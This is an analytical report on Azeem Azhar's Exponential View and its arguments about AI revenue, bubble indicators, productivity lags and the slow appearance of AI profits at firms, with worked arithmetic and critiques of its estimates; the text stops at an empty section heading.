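# Exponential View on AI, productivity and jobs

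## What Exponential View is and how it approaches the economy

Exponential View is a newsletter, podcast and research group that follows how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), change business and the wider economy. Azeem Azhar, a British entrepreneur and investor, founded it and runs it from London. He worked early in his career as a journalist for The Economist and The Guardian. He then started PeerIndex, a machine-learning company that ranked people's influence on Twitter, and sold it in the mid-2010s.

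In November 2026 the group had about ten people, with backgrounds from astrophysics to consulting, and nearly 170,000 subscribers on the publishing platform Substack, according to *Model Behavior*, an interview on Substack's site (Azhar and Swedback, 2026). The subscriber count does not separate paying readers from free ones. Subscribers get two editions a week, and a weekly podcast features either an expert guest or Azhar's own analysis. On a version of the site that advertises his talks, Azhar gives a larger figure of 286,000 weekly readers but doesn't explain how he reached it, so the Substack number is safer to use.

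Azhar and his managing director, Marija Gavrilov, call the group "a research studio, not a newsroom" in *Where we're taking Exponential View next* (2026). The same post announces their first executive editor, Greg Williams, who had run WIRED UK for nearly a decade. The group sells interpretation in the form of essays, frameworks and estimates, including an annual report, *The State of the AI Economy*, that adds up what customers pay for generative AI.

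### Funding and interests

Subscriptions are Exponential View's largest source of income, Gavrilov told Substack. The group also publishes the AI Investment Brief, a weekly newsletter for professional investors, and some material appears in both. *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026), a market note sent to Exponential View readers on 10 November, had gone to the Brief's readers the day before. Azhar also takes on about 25 speaking and briefing engagements a year, and names BMW, Coca-Cola and PwC among his clients.

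He also invests in the technologies he writes about, and by January 2025 he had backed more than 50 startups. In *Exponential Views on AI and Humanity's Greatest Challenges* (2025), an episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, he recommended two AI tools, Fyxer and Wordware, and disclosed a stake in each. More recently he has moved towards public companies, because private ones take a long time and give an investor little control.

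Most of these interests favor promoting AI. An investor in AI companies gains when other people think well of AI, and a speaker on AI gains when boards think it urgent. The subscriptions partly offset this, since professional investors lose money on bad advice and would presumably pay for a well-timed warning as readily as for good news.

Bias could enter through the choice of subject, the reading of ambiguous numbers, and the values an analyst estimates when a company publishes none. *Madness and mayhem* is an example. AI shares were falling, and quarterly growth at the AI company Anthropic had dropped from 147% to 45%. Azhar read this as Anthropic falling back into line with a fast-growing market, and the sell-off as "a flight to quality, not a collapse". He may be right, but the same figures would also support a gloomier account. The show notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Looking Up The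 AI Exponential with Azeem Azhar* record his view that startups, not established firms, will bring the real disruption. That view also suits an investor with stakes in dozens of startups.

His interests cannot change the sales in a company's audited accounts, a government's productivity statistics, the findings of economists who have no tie to him, or arithmetic that any reader can redo. But outsiders cannot redo all of the arithmetic, because some posts are partly behind a paywall and Williams describes much of the group's sourcing as proprietary.

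### Falling costs and slow institutions

Azhar set out his general view in a 2021 book, published as *Exponential* in Britain and *The Exponential Age* in the United States. His view rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, which keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. He expects four of these to define the coming decades. Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate* (2021) lists them as computing, renewables, biotech and additive manufacturing (3D printing for industry). Such technologies are rare, but Azhar claims that several are now maturing together and that their costs fall by a large percentage every year for decades.

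His main explanation is learning, as he said in a Cambridge talk (transcript in Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *Azeem Azhar*, 2022). In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of a plane fell as manufacturers built more of them. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, the cost after *n* doublings is 0.8ⁿ of the original, or about 11% after ten. Because the law ties cost to cumulative output, costs fall exponentially over time only while that output keeps doubling at a regular pace, which requires buyers as well as engineers. Azhar adds two other drivers: standard parts, which widen a product's market and let makers carry lessons from one product to the next, and networks of trade, finance and information, which spread goods and know-how faster.

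Gene sequencing shows the effect of compounding. By Azhar's figures, reading one human genome cost about $1 billion in 2000 and $100 to $200 in 2022. The price fell by a factor of at least five million in 22 years, or roughly by half every year on average. Ten halvings bring $1 billion down to about $977,000, which is still a price for research institutes, and twelve more bring it to about $240. The first ten halvings removed more than $999 million from the price but changed little for patients. It became possible for an ordinary doctor to consult a patient's genome only after the last twelve, which removed less than $1 million. Azhar is interested in this later stage, when a capability becomes cheap enough that people put it to uses nobody had planned and new businesses grow up around it.

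He forecasts by extending a past trend and treating the result as a baseline. In the Super Data Science interview, he estimated that the world's total computing capacity had grown by about 65% a year since 1972, and said that assuming this growth would stop was more radical than assuming it would continue. In the same answer he said that ten more years of it would bring a millionfold increase, which is wrong. Growth of 65% a year gives about a 150-fold increase in ten years, and a millionfold increase takes nearly 28 years.

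Azhar himself raised the standard objection to extrapolation, that a turkey judging from its own experience will expect food and kindness right up to the day before Thanksgiving. He replies that the computing curve, unlike the turkey's, has known causes. When engineers could no longer shrink circuits easily, they ran more chips in parallel, and when the links between those chips became the bottleneck, they built faster links. Ingenuity, profit and growing markets keep leading to such fixes. He also grants that growth follows an S-curve, with an exponential phase that tails off. His reply is a good reason to expect the trend in computing to last a while, but it doesn't help predict when growth will slow.

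Going from computing to the whole economy is a much bigger step. Economists usually measure economic progress by labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and a cheap input raises it only as far as people can use that input to produce more. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours of work and AI could do four of them. If those four hours shrink to nothing, the claim takes six hours and labour productivity rises by two-thirds. That gain happens only once, and a further thousandfold fall in the cost of computing would add almost nothing.

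Azhar accepts the point. In the August 2026 *Full Transcript* of the investment podcast The Intangible Economy, he compared a firm to a family on a walk with grandparents in their 80s, where everyone ends up at the pace of the slowest. When work that AI has sped up reaches a step without AI, the firm loses the extra speed and keeps only the cost saving. He answers that firms can redesign the whole process, including the slow steps, as factories eventually did around the electric motor, though they will spend money for some time before they see a return. That is a reasonable answer, but his argument then no longer rests on the cost curve, because how fast firms reorganise depends on managers, workers and rules.

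The second half of the book also begins there. Azhar uses "exponential gap" to mean the distance between fast-improving technology and the firms, laws and other institutions that adapt more slowly. He counts habits and customs as institutions, and his favourite small example is whether teenagers may use their phones at dinner, since families had no rule for this when smartphones arrived. In a more recent example, an economics professor at Brown University let students take a midterm exam in their rooms, and they averaged 96%. When he announced a closed-book final, 18% dropped out, and scores fell by half. Azhar complains that universities had long rewarded scores over learning, and that students can now use AI to get the scores.

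The optimism and the worry therefore both come from falling costs. The faster costs fall, the more people can do and the further the rules lag behind. Azhar doubts that any country could slow the technology much, since a country that tried would fall behind competitors and forgo the benefits. But he rejects the idea that technology develops along a fixed path, and thinks societies can steer it. His remedies therefore mostly aim to make institutions flexible, resilient and open to wide participation. He likes the "sandboxes" in which some financial regulators let firms try new products under observation. Open Forum's review of the book adds a digital bill of rights against arbitrary treatment by companies and governments, and public pools of data managed by volunteers.

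The weak part of this picture is the slow line, which stands for institutional change. Anyone can plot the price of sequencing, but institutional change has no unit, so nobody can measure the gap in the same way. Institutions also change in jumps. By Azhar's own account, the Chinese authorities let technology firms experiment freely and then quickly cracked down on them. The gap is more useful for noticing problems than for making quantitative forecasts. Azhar has also made it less prominent in how he presents himself to companies. The book's argument led him to call for a "systemic overhaul", while his speaker site has the line "I don't do policy. I do deployment".

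### The evidence it uses

Azhar defends working from imperfect evidence because good statistics come too late. By the time official data show clearly what AI has done to productivity, investors and managers will have made the decisions that the data would have informed. Exponential View tries to give them evidence they can use in the meantime, though this evidence varies a good deal in what it can prove.

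Company accounts are the firmest evidence. A regulatory filing shows what a firm sold under its own accounting rules, but often not how much of that was AI, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon do not consistently report their AI businesses separately. Firms' figures may not be comparable either. When customers buy AI through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *An update on AI's most important number*. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found that filings and executives' disclosures supported $63 billion to $73 billion of AI revenue as of May 2026, and treats that as a conservative floor. To estimate revenue above such a floor, Exponential View uses press leaks and its own financial models. It gives every number a confidence rating, which does not reduce the guesswork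 but helps readers see where it is.

The team also goes through transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies take questions from investors. It covers the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and picks out statements about AI that include a number, then sorts them into categories such as cost savings and new revenue. The number lets others check the claim later. Until they do, the claim shows only what executives are willing to tell shareholders, and a company whose project failed has little reason to mention it. As of August 2026, the team had sorted these claims by type but had not yet weighed them by size.

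Payment records avoid the problem of companies exaggerating their use of AI, though they don't show whether the spending did any good. Azhar cites data from Ramp, a payments company with about 70,000 American business customers, showing median AI spending of $11 per employee per month. The typical American firm probably spends less, since Ramp's customers lean towards technology.

The best material for that is academic. In a working paper, which researchers circulate before peer review, economists may isolate AI's effect by comparing similar workers or firms with and without it, which they can't do with filings or payment records. But a result for one occupation and last year's model may not hold for another occupation or this year's model, and authors often revise their estimates before publication.

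Azhar readily criticises studies that go against him, sometimes with reason. In *Sunday edition 541* (2025) he dismissed a much-quoted finding that 95% of companies' AI pilots had no effect on profit, saying its method was deeply flawed. He also questioned a US Census Bureau survey that seemed to show AI use among large firms falling to about 12%. He wrote that most industries showed rising use when the data were split by sector, and that the jagged swings were probably sampling error. His warning about sampling error is sound for the headline figure, but it also applies to the sector figures, which rest on smaller samples and should be noisier still.

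Azhar also draws on conversations with chief executives, and says he speaks to between 60 and 100 a year in Europe and the United States. In 2026 they were telling him that gains in the tens of millions of dollars came fairly easily but gains in the hundreds of millions did not, and hardly any planned to slow down. These conversations can show where projects get stuck long before a survey does. They are poor evidence of how common anything is, because executives who make time for Azhar are likely to be more interested in AI than most, and outsiders can't check what they said.

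### Prism

The group built Prism, an internal research system that stores and indexes what the team reads, from academic papers and tweets to Azhar's notes on news articles. Anyone on the team can search it and ask it questions. Azhar uses it to keep the group's work consistent. He told Substack that a research house may change its mind, but should do so deliberately. For example, if he had been enthusiastic about self-driving cars and then wrote a harsh piece about them, he would need to tell readers that his view had changed.

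Prism can help a writer notice a contradiction with something the group thought a month earlier. It doesn't test whether either view was right, and an error that the team repeats every week will look consistent. It also contains only what the team chose to read. Azhar seems aware of a related danger, that AI models pull a writer back towards conventional opinion, so he starts nearly every piece with a fountain pen. He takes a model's strongly negative response to an idea as a sign that the idea is new, though he admits that such an idea may be "either really good or really bad".

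## What customers spend on AI, and whether the boom is a bubble

Chip makers and cloud companies publish their sales and spending, so the technology industry's investment in AI is fairly easy to track, but what customers pay for the results is much harder to find out. Exponential View published an estimate on 25 June 2026 in *The State of the AI Economy*, a deck of about 65 slides. Azhar thinks customer spending decides whether an investment boom survives. He told the economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Talking With Azeem Azhar*, that American railroads got into trouble in the 1870s and 1880s because companies had laid track where there were no towns, and the revenue never came.

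### How the count works

The team examined more than 1,000 companies that claim to sell generative AI and built financial models of the largest. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary that followed a session with Exponential View's William Gildea, says the team traced every line of revenue to a filing, but Azhar told The Intangible Economy that the team could do this only where filings existed. The team then checked the total against physical facts, such as how many chips a company had bought and how much power its data centres could draw.

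The main difficulty is that AI companies are one another's customers. If someone spends $1 with OpenAI, and OpenAI pays Microsoft 60 cents of it to run the servers, the two companies report $1.60 in revenue between them. Azhar counts only the customer's $1. Longer chains inflate the total further. Business Engineer follows $100 spent on Cursor, an AI coding tool. Cursor pays about $60 of it to a lab such as Anthropic to use its models, and the lab pays about $30 of that to a cloud company. Together, the three companies report $190. Deduplicated revenue counts only what each company keeps ($40, $30 and $30), which adds up to the customer's $100.

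The total excludes China and chip sales, which are an investment by cloud companies. It includes spending by consumers and businesses, as well as what AI labs pay cloud companies for capacity to train new models. When a lab pays for training with money raised from investors, no customer outside the industry has paid for anything yet. These training payments could be large. If every dollar followed the Cursor example, cloud companies would keep 30% of the total, but Business Engineer puts their share in early 2026 at 82%. The difference presumably comes partly from ordinary businesses buying AI directly from cloud companies and partly from training. Separating the two would help readers who worry that AI companies are paying each other with investors' money.

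### What it found

The report put trailing revenue (sales over the past twelve months) at $110 billion. The run rate (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $175 billion. Azhar had given Krugman lower figures on 12 June, and he published higher ones in the autumn.

| Period ending | Trailing revenue | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 (preview) | $90 billion | $150 billion | Krugman |
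| June 2026 | $110 billion | $175 billion | The Intangible Economy |
| October 2026 | $188 billion | $345 billion | Azhar |

The June figures fit together. A run rate of $175 billion means $14.6 billion in the last month. Growth had held at around 35% a quarter for more than a year, according to *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary with the same title as the report on a forum of the investment association CFA UK. That is about 10.5% a month, so each earlier month is the following one divided by 1.105. The twelve months then add up to

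14.6 × (1 − 1.105⁻¹²) ÷ (1 − 1.105⁻¹) ≈ $107 billion,

which is close to the published $110 billion. This rules out a slip in the arithmetic. It can't show that the level is right, because the figures would fit just as well if every month were 20% too high.

The preview gives a rough idea of the margin of error. One more month of growth would have taken the run rate from $150 billion to about $166 billion and the trailing total from $90 billion to about $100 billion. The remaining $10 billion or so must have come from revisions to the team's estimates. The report also came out before the end of June, so part of that month's figure was a projection.

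Exponential View estimates that generative AI revenue is growing three times as fast as revenue from the internet, mobile apps or cloud computing did. The comparison adjusts for inflation and measures each technology from its starting year (1995 for the internet, 2023 for generative AI). AI's faster growth is partly due to earlier technologies, as well as to demand for AI, because ChatGPT reached people who already had a computer, an internet connection and a way to pay. A household in 1995 needed a computer and a connection before it could buy anything online.

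Spending on AI is still small relative to the economy. The report puts AI revenue at the equivalent of 0.42% of American GDP, against 9.4% for the whole information technology sector. This slightly overstates AI's share of the American economy, because the revenue comes from many countries. Azhar told Krugman that about $60 billion of the $90 billion was American, or roughly 0.2% of a $32 trillion economy. AI is also a minor cost for most companies that use it. Uber lets each engineer spend up to $1,500 a month on AI, which puts the company in the top tenth of spenders. For 5,000 engineers, that comes to at most $90 million a year, or about 0.6% of what Uber spends on staff.

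### Objections to the figures

June's run rate, which multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, proved too low as a forecast, since sales in the twelve months to October had already passed it. Critics often object that annualising makes one good month look like a year's sales. People do confuse these figures, and the CFA UK summary presented the trailing total as revenue for 2025 and the run rate as a forecast for 2026.

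Azhar wrote that the October run rate was 4.2 times its level of a year earlier, which works out at about 43% a quarter. That is correct as an average, but the run rate grew by about 33% a quarter in the eight months to June and then by about 66% a quarter, from $175 billion in June to $345 billion in October. Either spending sped up sharply in the summer or the team raised its estimates again. Azhar thought that Anthropic, growing at 45% a quarter, was only keeping pace with the market. If the market really grew by 66% a quarter after June, Anthropic was losing ground.

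The economist Brad DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, accepts the estimate that customers paid about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but questions what it means. Customers may have found AI useful, or they may have been building the engineering skills to use later models that will be. DeLong says nobody knows which. Azhar partly concedes the point. He told Krugman that the American spending was still experimental once spread over thousands of firms, and that executives who could show no gain yet were planning to spend more anyway. Spending on preparation is easier to cut, because a firm practising for 2028 doesn't yet depend on AI the way a firm that uses it to answer customers does.

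DeLong also compares the $30 billion with the nearly $100 billion that Nvidia and other chip designers took in during the same quarter. That comparison is too harsh, because a cloud company uses a chip for years and customers pay for only a few months of that use each quarter.

Dubach's floor of $63 billion to $73 billion is much lower than Exponential View's estimate, mainly because he counts only business customers and leaves out consumers who pay for chatbots. The two estimates can therefore both be right. Dubach also shows that "AI revenue" means little without a definition, since four well-known figures published in 2025 ranged from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. Exponential View's estimate is near the lower end of that range.

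### Anthropic's accounts

Outsiders had to guess at the finances of the big AI labs until October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and about $11.6 billion in the second.

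Exponential View's June figures imply about $40 billion for the whole industry in the second quarter, so Anthropic's sales were equal to nearly 30% of that. This isn't a true market share, because Anthropic's figure includes money it passes on to cloud companies, and nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, where it books the full price. But the accounts do show that one very large part of the total is real and was growing extremely fast. They also support Azhar's explanation that his team's earlier forecasts for 2026 were too low because Anthropic did better than expected.

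The headline loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is misleading because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge, which arose because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash. So customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's running costs, at least in that half-year, and investors' money can't account for much of what Anthropic paid cloud companies. OpenAI has published no such accounts, and its position could be quite different.

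Some of Anthropic's revenue looks insecure. Five customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its rules. Its commitments to buy computing are a larger risk. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. After an amended filing, Will Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?* puts them at $895 billion, with about half due before the end of 2030. That half comes to around $110 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue, which the amended filing puts at $17.0 billion, is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic has therefore promised to buy more computing than its present customers could fund. The cloud companies are relying on such promises as they build, so a lab that could not meet its commitments would hurt its suppliers too.

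### The five gauges

Azhar uses five gauges to judge the boom as a whole. Each can be green, amber or red. He treats two reds as a reason for caution and three or more as a bubble.

The economic strain gauge measures AI capital expenditure, mainly on data centres and chips, as a share of GDP. The result depends on what counts as AI spending. According to Business Engineer, the large cloud companies and the "neoclouds", newer firms that rent out AI chips, will invest about $848 billion in 2026. That is 2.7% of American GDP. About $535 billion of it, or 1.7% of GDP, is above the trend from before the AI boom. With a red line at 2%, the gauge would be red if it counted all of this investment, but not if it counted only the part above trend.

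Industry strain is investment divided by revenue. Exponential View put it at 6.1 in September 2025 and 4.7 about five months later. The ratio improved because revenue grew faster than investment. It is even more sensitive to definitions. With the June 2026 figures, it is 3.1 using the $535 billion and the run rate, and 7.7 using the $848 billion and trailing revenue.

The report's better test is to compare AI revenue with depreciation, the part of a data centre's cost that companies assign to each period of its working life (about six years for the chips and 14 for the building). AI revenue first exceeded depreciation in the last quarter of 2025. By early 2026 depreciation took up 81% of the cloud companies' AI revenue, leaving a thin 19% for electricity, staff, interest and profit. The report puts a healthy share at 50%, which would take about $223 billion of revenue in 2026.

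The result also depends on how long the chips last. Exponential View calculates that a life of eight years would raise the 19% to 36%, and points out that some chips that old still earn good rents. But if chips last only four years and make up 60% of a data centre's cost, as they do in new ones, depreciation would be about 12% higher than revenue.

Revenue momentum, the speed at which sales grow, has been Azhar's strongest gauge, because sales growing at 35% a quarter double about every seven months. The boom depends on much of that growth continuing. Francis cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the building programme requires an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, while present uses could reach only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. To reach $6 trillion from Exponential View's figure of $345 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 77% a year for five years.

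Valuation heat compares share prices with earnings. Krugman was uneasy that AI-related companies made up about 40% of the value of the S&P 500 when AI sales were around half a percent of GDP. Azhar answered that these companies also earn a large share of all profits, and that railroads made up 60% of the American market in 1900. The point about profits is fair for companies such as Microsoft, which make most of their money outside AI. The railroad comparison is less reassuring, because by Azhar's own account the railroad busts had already happened by then. In July 2026, *Updating our AI bubble call*, in the newsletter econjared, argued that the gap had widened between companies' earnings and their spending and valuations.

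Funding quality refers to where the money for building comes from. Until 2024 the large cloud companies mostly paid out of their own profits, so a bad investment would have hurt mainly their shareholders. Since then they have relied increasingly on debt, leases and outside investors, and the neoclouds mostly borrow. Nvidia has also invested in its own customers. Francis values those stakes at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Azhar told Krugman in June that funding quality had definitely worsened over the previous nine months and that the debts of Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave looked very risky. He still thought funding quality was better than before past crashes, partly because investors could see which companies were in trouble, which they couldn't in 2008.

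### From the first readings to the autumn sell-off

Azhar's verdict has stayed the same. In September 2025 he called AI a boom, and he later preferred "stampede". In June 2026 he described a "demand-led boom" and saw no imminent problem. By November 2026 the group had published a post titled *Still no bubble*.

AI shares then fell sharply. In his note of 10 November, Azhar wrote that a correction had already begun when the Democrats won the midterm elections early that month, and that the Nasdaq 100, an index with many technology companies, then had its worst day since March 2020. He called the fall a flight to quality, meaning that investors were moving to safer investments. He expected the Democrats to make data centres more expensive, which would favour the largest cloud companies. He thought the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, were the most vulnerable,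 and that an Anthropic IPO at a sensible price would steady the sector.

The IPO came nine days later and partly supported his view. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American indexes hit seven-month lows. That puts the offer price at about $83, above the $70 to $78 estimated two days before in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors wanted Anthropic's shares while they were selling others, as they would in a move to quality. But the IPO didn't steady the rest of the market that day, and strong first-day demand is also common in bubbles.

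A falling market doesn't prove the critics right either. Ed Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complains that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He has a point, since a warning can be sound years before prices fall, but a warning without a date can't be proved wrong. The claim that there is no bubble yet has a similar weakness, because it seems right until a crash happens.

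### Can a few past booms supply the thresholds?

The red lines on the dashboard are based on past booms, and Azhar's usual examples are the railroads, the dot-com and telecoms boom, and the housing bubble. With so few cases and five gauges, an analyst who already knows how each boom ended can nearly always find lines that separate the good endings from the bad, but those lines may not work for the next boom.

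Counting reds also treats the gauges as independent, but industry strain and revenue momentum both depend on Exponential View's revenue estimate. If customers cut their AI spending, both gauges would worsen, share prices would probably drop, and lenders would become warier. The dashboard could go from one red to four within a few months, by which time investors would already have lost money.

Exponential View's *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, which found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of the peak. As in those booms, investors can buy shares in companies devoted to AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. AI differs in that it already has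 customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years. That is about 13% a quarter, far below the recent pace, and companies can still cancel chips that have not arrived.

These findings make "no bubble" harder to defend than the dashboard did. If three in four such booms fail, the odds of a bust start at 3 to 1. Strong revenue lowers those odds only if it was more common in the booms that lasted than in the busts, and it would have to have been three times as common to make the odds even. Gildea's 200 cases might be enough to find out. He could also set the red lines using half of the cases and check how well they identify the busts in the other half, though reliable revenue and funding figures for the eighteenth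 century are probably scarce.

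## Why firms see little profit from AI so far

Customers are paying far more for AI than they did a year ago, but most of the firms that buy it can't yet show a profit from it. Azhar and Warren (2026) try to explain the delay in *Why AI isn't showing up on your bottom line*. Their essay opens with an executive at a technology company who has about a thousand engineers, nearly all using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Each engineer gets more done, but the company doesn't gain in proportion. In her words, "one plus one plus one plus one equals one-and-a-half". Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, similarly said in May 2026 that his company was probably releasing more software, but that he found it very hard to connect this to more useful features for customers.

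Only 27% of executives say that AI has met their expectations for return on investment, yet firms keep buying it. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic rose from about a dozen in 2024 to more than 1,000 by May 2026. The 27% figure measures satisfaction rather than profit. An executive who hoped for a 20% gain and got 5% would be disappointed, while one who expected little and got little might not be. Azhar and Warren say they can't tell whether the expectations were too high or too low.

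### From the light bulb to the assembly line

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics, which is now called the Solow paradox. This held for a few more years, but American labour productivity then grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to Chad Syverson (2026). The economic historian Paul David had explained the delay in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors, drawing on Warren Devine's history of factory power. Azhar and Warren take their three stages from David and Devine.

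In factories before electricity, a steam engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand in lines beneath the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. Factory owners first used electricity for lighting, which was safer than gas, cleaner than oil, and could add an hour to the working day. But the work still moved through the same sequence of people and machines. The AI counterpart to electric lighting is a chatbot or "copilot" that helps one employee write an email or some code faster.

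In the second stage, owners put electric motors into the old layout, mainly to save money. The engineer Louis Bell estimated in 1891 that a small engine could burn five to seven times as much coal as a big central plant for the same power, so buying power from the plant made sense. Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could switch off an idle department, as curious-abhinav explains in *AI's three stage revolution*, but belts still determined where the machines stood. A firm does something similar when it puts AI into one existing process, such as checking invoices, and leaves the steps around it unchanged.

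In the third stage, unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the belts disappeared. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and Henry Ford built his moving assembly line on this principle. The counterpart is an AI-native firm, where AI carries a job through many steps without a person approving each one. Azhar told The Intangible Economy that buying more copilot licences will not turn an old firm into an AI-native one, just as adding more light bulbs would not have produced an assembly line. He puts most companies in the first or second stage and thinks Anthropic may be the first to reach the third.

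Azhar calls the obstacle between the stages "congestion". Suppose programmers write twice as much code, but the people who review it can get through only 10% more. Customers then receive at most 10% more software, and the rest waits in a queue. If AI speeds up the reviewers too, the queue moves to the lawyers or the sales team. A firm can clear the queue by removing the human checks, but many of those checks exist because mistakes are expensive. Azhar's own AI agent shows why they are hard to remove. He told Krugman in June 2026 that it was sometimes sublime but broke every four or five days.

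Krugman also pointed out that the amount of code had grown enormously while the number of usable applications had not. Azhar replied that two-thirds of the energy in a barrel of oil is wasted as heat, and that the economy has tolerated this for a century. That comparison explains why useful software might grow more slowly than code, but not why it would hardly grow at all, since people who burned more oil did get more useful energy.

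Congestion can also ease without any rise in profit. If every insurer buys the same AI at the same price, competition will push them to pass the savings on to customers. In the podcast version of the essay, also called *Why AI isn't showing up on your bottom line*, Azhar argues that a firm gets a lasting advantage over its rivals only in the third stage. AI could therefore raise productivity without raising most firms' profits.

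History suggests a long wait. Azhar puts the lag between the opening of Edison's Pearl Street power station in 1882 and the rise in productivity at 35 years. Rinehart (2026), citing David in testimony to the US Senate, dates the change to after 1914–17, when looser regulation let manufacturers experiment. The gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts cited by the IMF (2025). Azhar expects AI to move faster because computers and the internet are already in place and modern firms are practised at reorganising. But factory owners eventually had to replace worn-out equipment and could then choose a new layout, whereas nothing forces a hospital's managers to reconsider its approval rules, because rules don't wear out.

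Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, also calls electrification a good choice of precedent, but gives equal weight to two others. The great productivity boom after the Second World War didn't come from radical new technology, and the boom that computers eventually produced faded after about ten years. Firms could reorganise around AI successfully and still get only a short burst of growth.

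### The productivity J-curve

Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock developed the productivity J-curve, a more precise version of David's argument. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to retrain staff and design new processes, and this work has lasting value. Accountants record the wages for this work as a cost but don't record the new processes as an asset, so measured productivity falls at first.

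A hypothetical insurer has 100 employees, who each handle 100 claims a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI for a year, and then they return to their old jobs.

| Year | Staff on claims | Staff on redesign | Claims handled | Claims per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Redesign | 90 | 10 | 9,000 | 90 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 12,000 | 120 |

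Measured productivity falls by 10% in the redesign year. But if the new process is worth the 1,000 claims that the ten employees would have handled, the insurer produced as much as before. The accounts leave out the new process, though they would have included an office extension if the employees had built one instead. The error later reverses, and measured productivity of 120 overstates the insurer's efficiency. The new process now helps do the work, and if it counts as an input equal to five extra employees, productivity is 12,000 ÷ 105, or about 114.

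Now suppose a second insurer does the same, but its redesign fails. It also handles 90 claims per employee in the redesign year, then goes back to 100. Nobody could tell the two insurers apart during that year, which is why Azhar thinks losses alone can't show whether a company is using AI well. The second insurer's fall in productivity was real, though, because its staff had built nothing of value.

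Azhar uses both congestion and the J-curve to explain the missing profit, but they apply to different firms. The J-curve applies only to firms that are investing heavily in reorganisation. A firm that has bought copilot licences and changed nothing else isn't on a J-curve, and waiting won't help it. If most companies are still at that stage, the J-curve can't explain most of the missing profit.

For hidden investment to lower measured American output by 1%, firms would also have to put about $320 billion a year into unrecorded reorganisation. That is more than five times what American customers spent on AI in the year to May 2026. Investment on this scale is possible, but there's little evidence of it. Azhar asked his host on The Intangible Economy, an investor who studies intangible assets, whether official data would show such a rise. The host had seen some firms shifting towards jobs that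 complement AI, but he hadn't been able to link this to better results.

### Results at individual companies

Azhar's best examples come from banking. Exponential View (2025) reported that BNY, with 117 AI systems in use, had cut its cost per custody trade by about 5% and its cost of valuing a fund by 15%. BNY had spent years restructuring first, which fits Azhar's argument that firms have to reorganise before they see gains. But some of the savings may have come from the restructuring alone, without AI. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that $2 billion of spending on AI had produced about $2 billion of benefit. Azhar calls this the best example, but on those figures JPMorgan had only broken even.

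Azhar told Krugman that of about 30 finance businesses he had spoken to in New York, none could point to an improvement of even 0.1% from their AI investments, though all planned to spend more the next year. Executives also tell him that gains in the tens of millions of dollars come fairly easily. Both can be true, because a gain of $30 million at a company with $50 billion in sales is only 0.06% of sales. He also said that just under 30% of S&P 500 companies had described a generative AI project with a measurable result, but a company can be counted on the basis of one successful project, however small.

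Surveys of executives give lower figures the more they ask for:

- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that about 70% of firms used AI and about 20% reported productivity gains, as summarised in Exponential View's *Agents & the tedium frontier* (2026). Senior executives used AI tools for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.
- Fewer than one company in ten was getting meaningful value from AI at scale, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Your AI Investment Isn't Paying Off Yet. Here's Why* (2026), which draws on studies by BCG, McKinsey and MIT.

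Azhar accepted the finding that four in five firms saw no gain from AI. He expects the gains to spread in bursts, with firms that have good managers and enough capital moving first. Progress would then look smooth from a distance but like a "juddery staircase" up close. That is plausible, but the same pattern would fit almost any technology, including one whose benefits never spread beyond the best-run firms.

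### Revenue per employee

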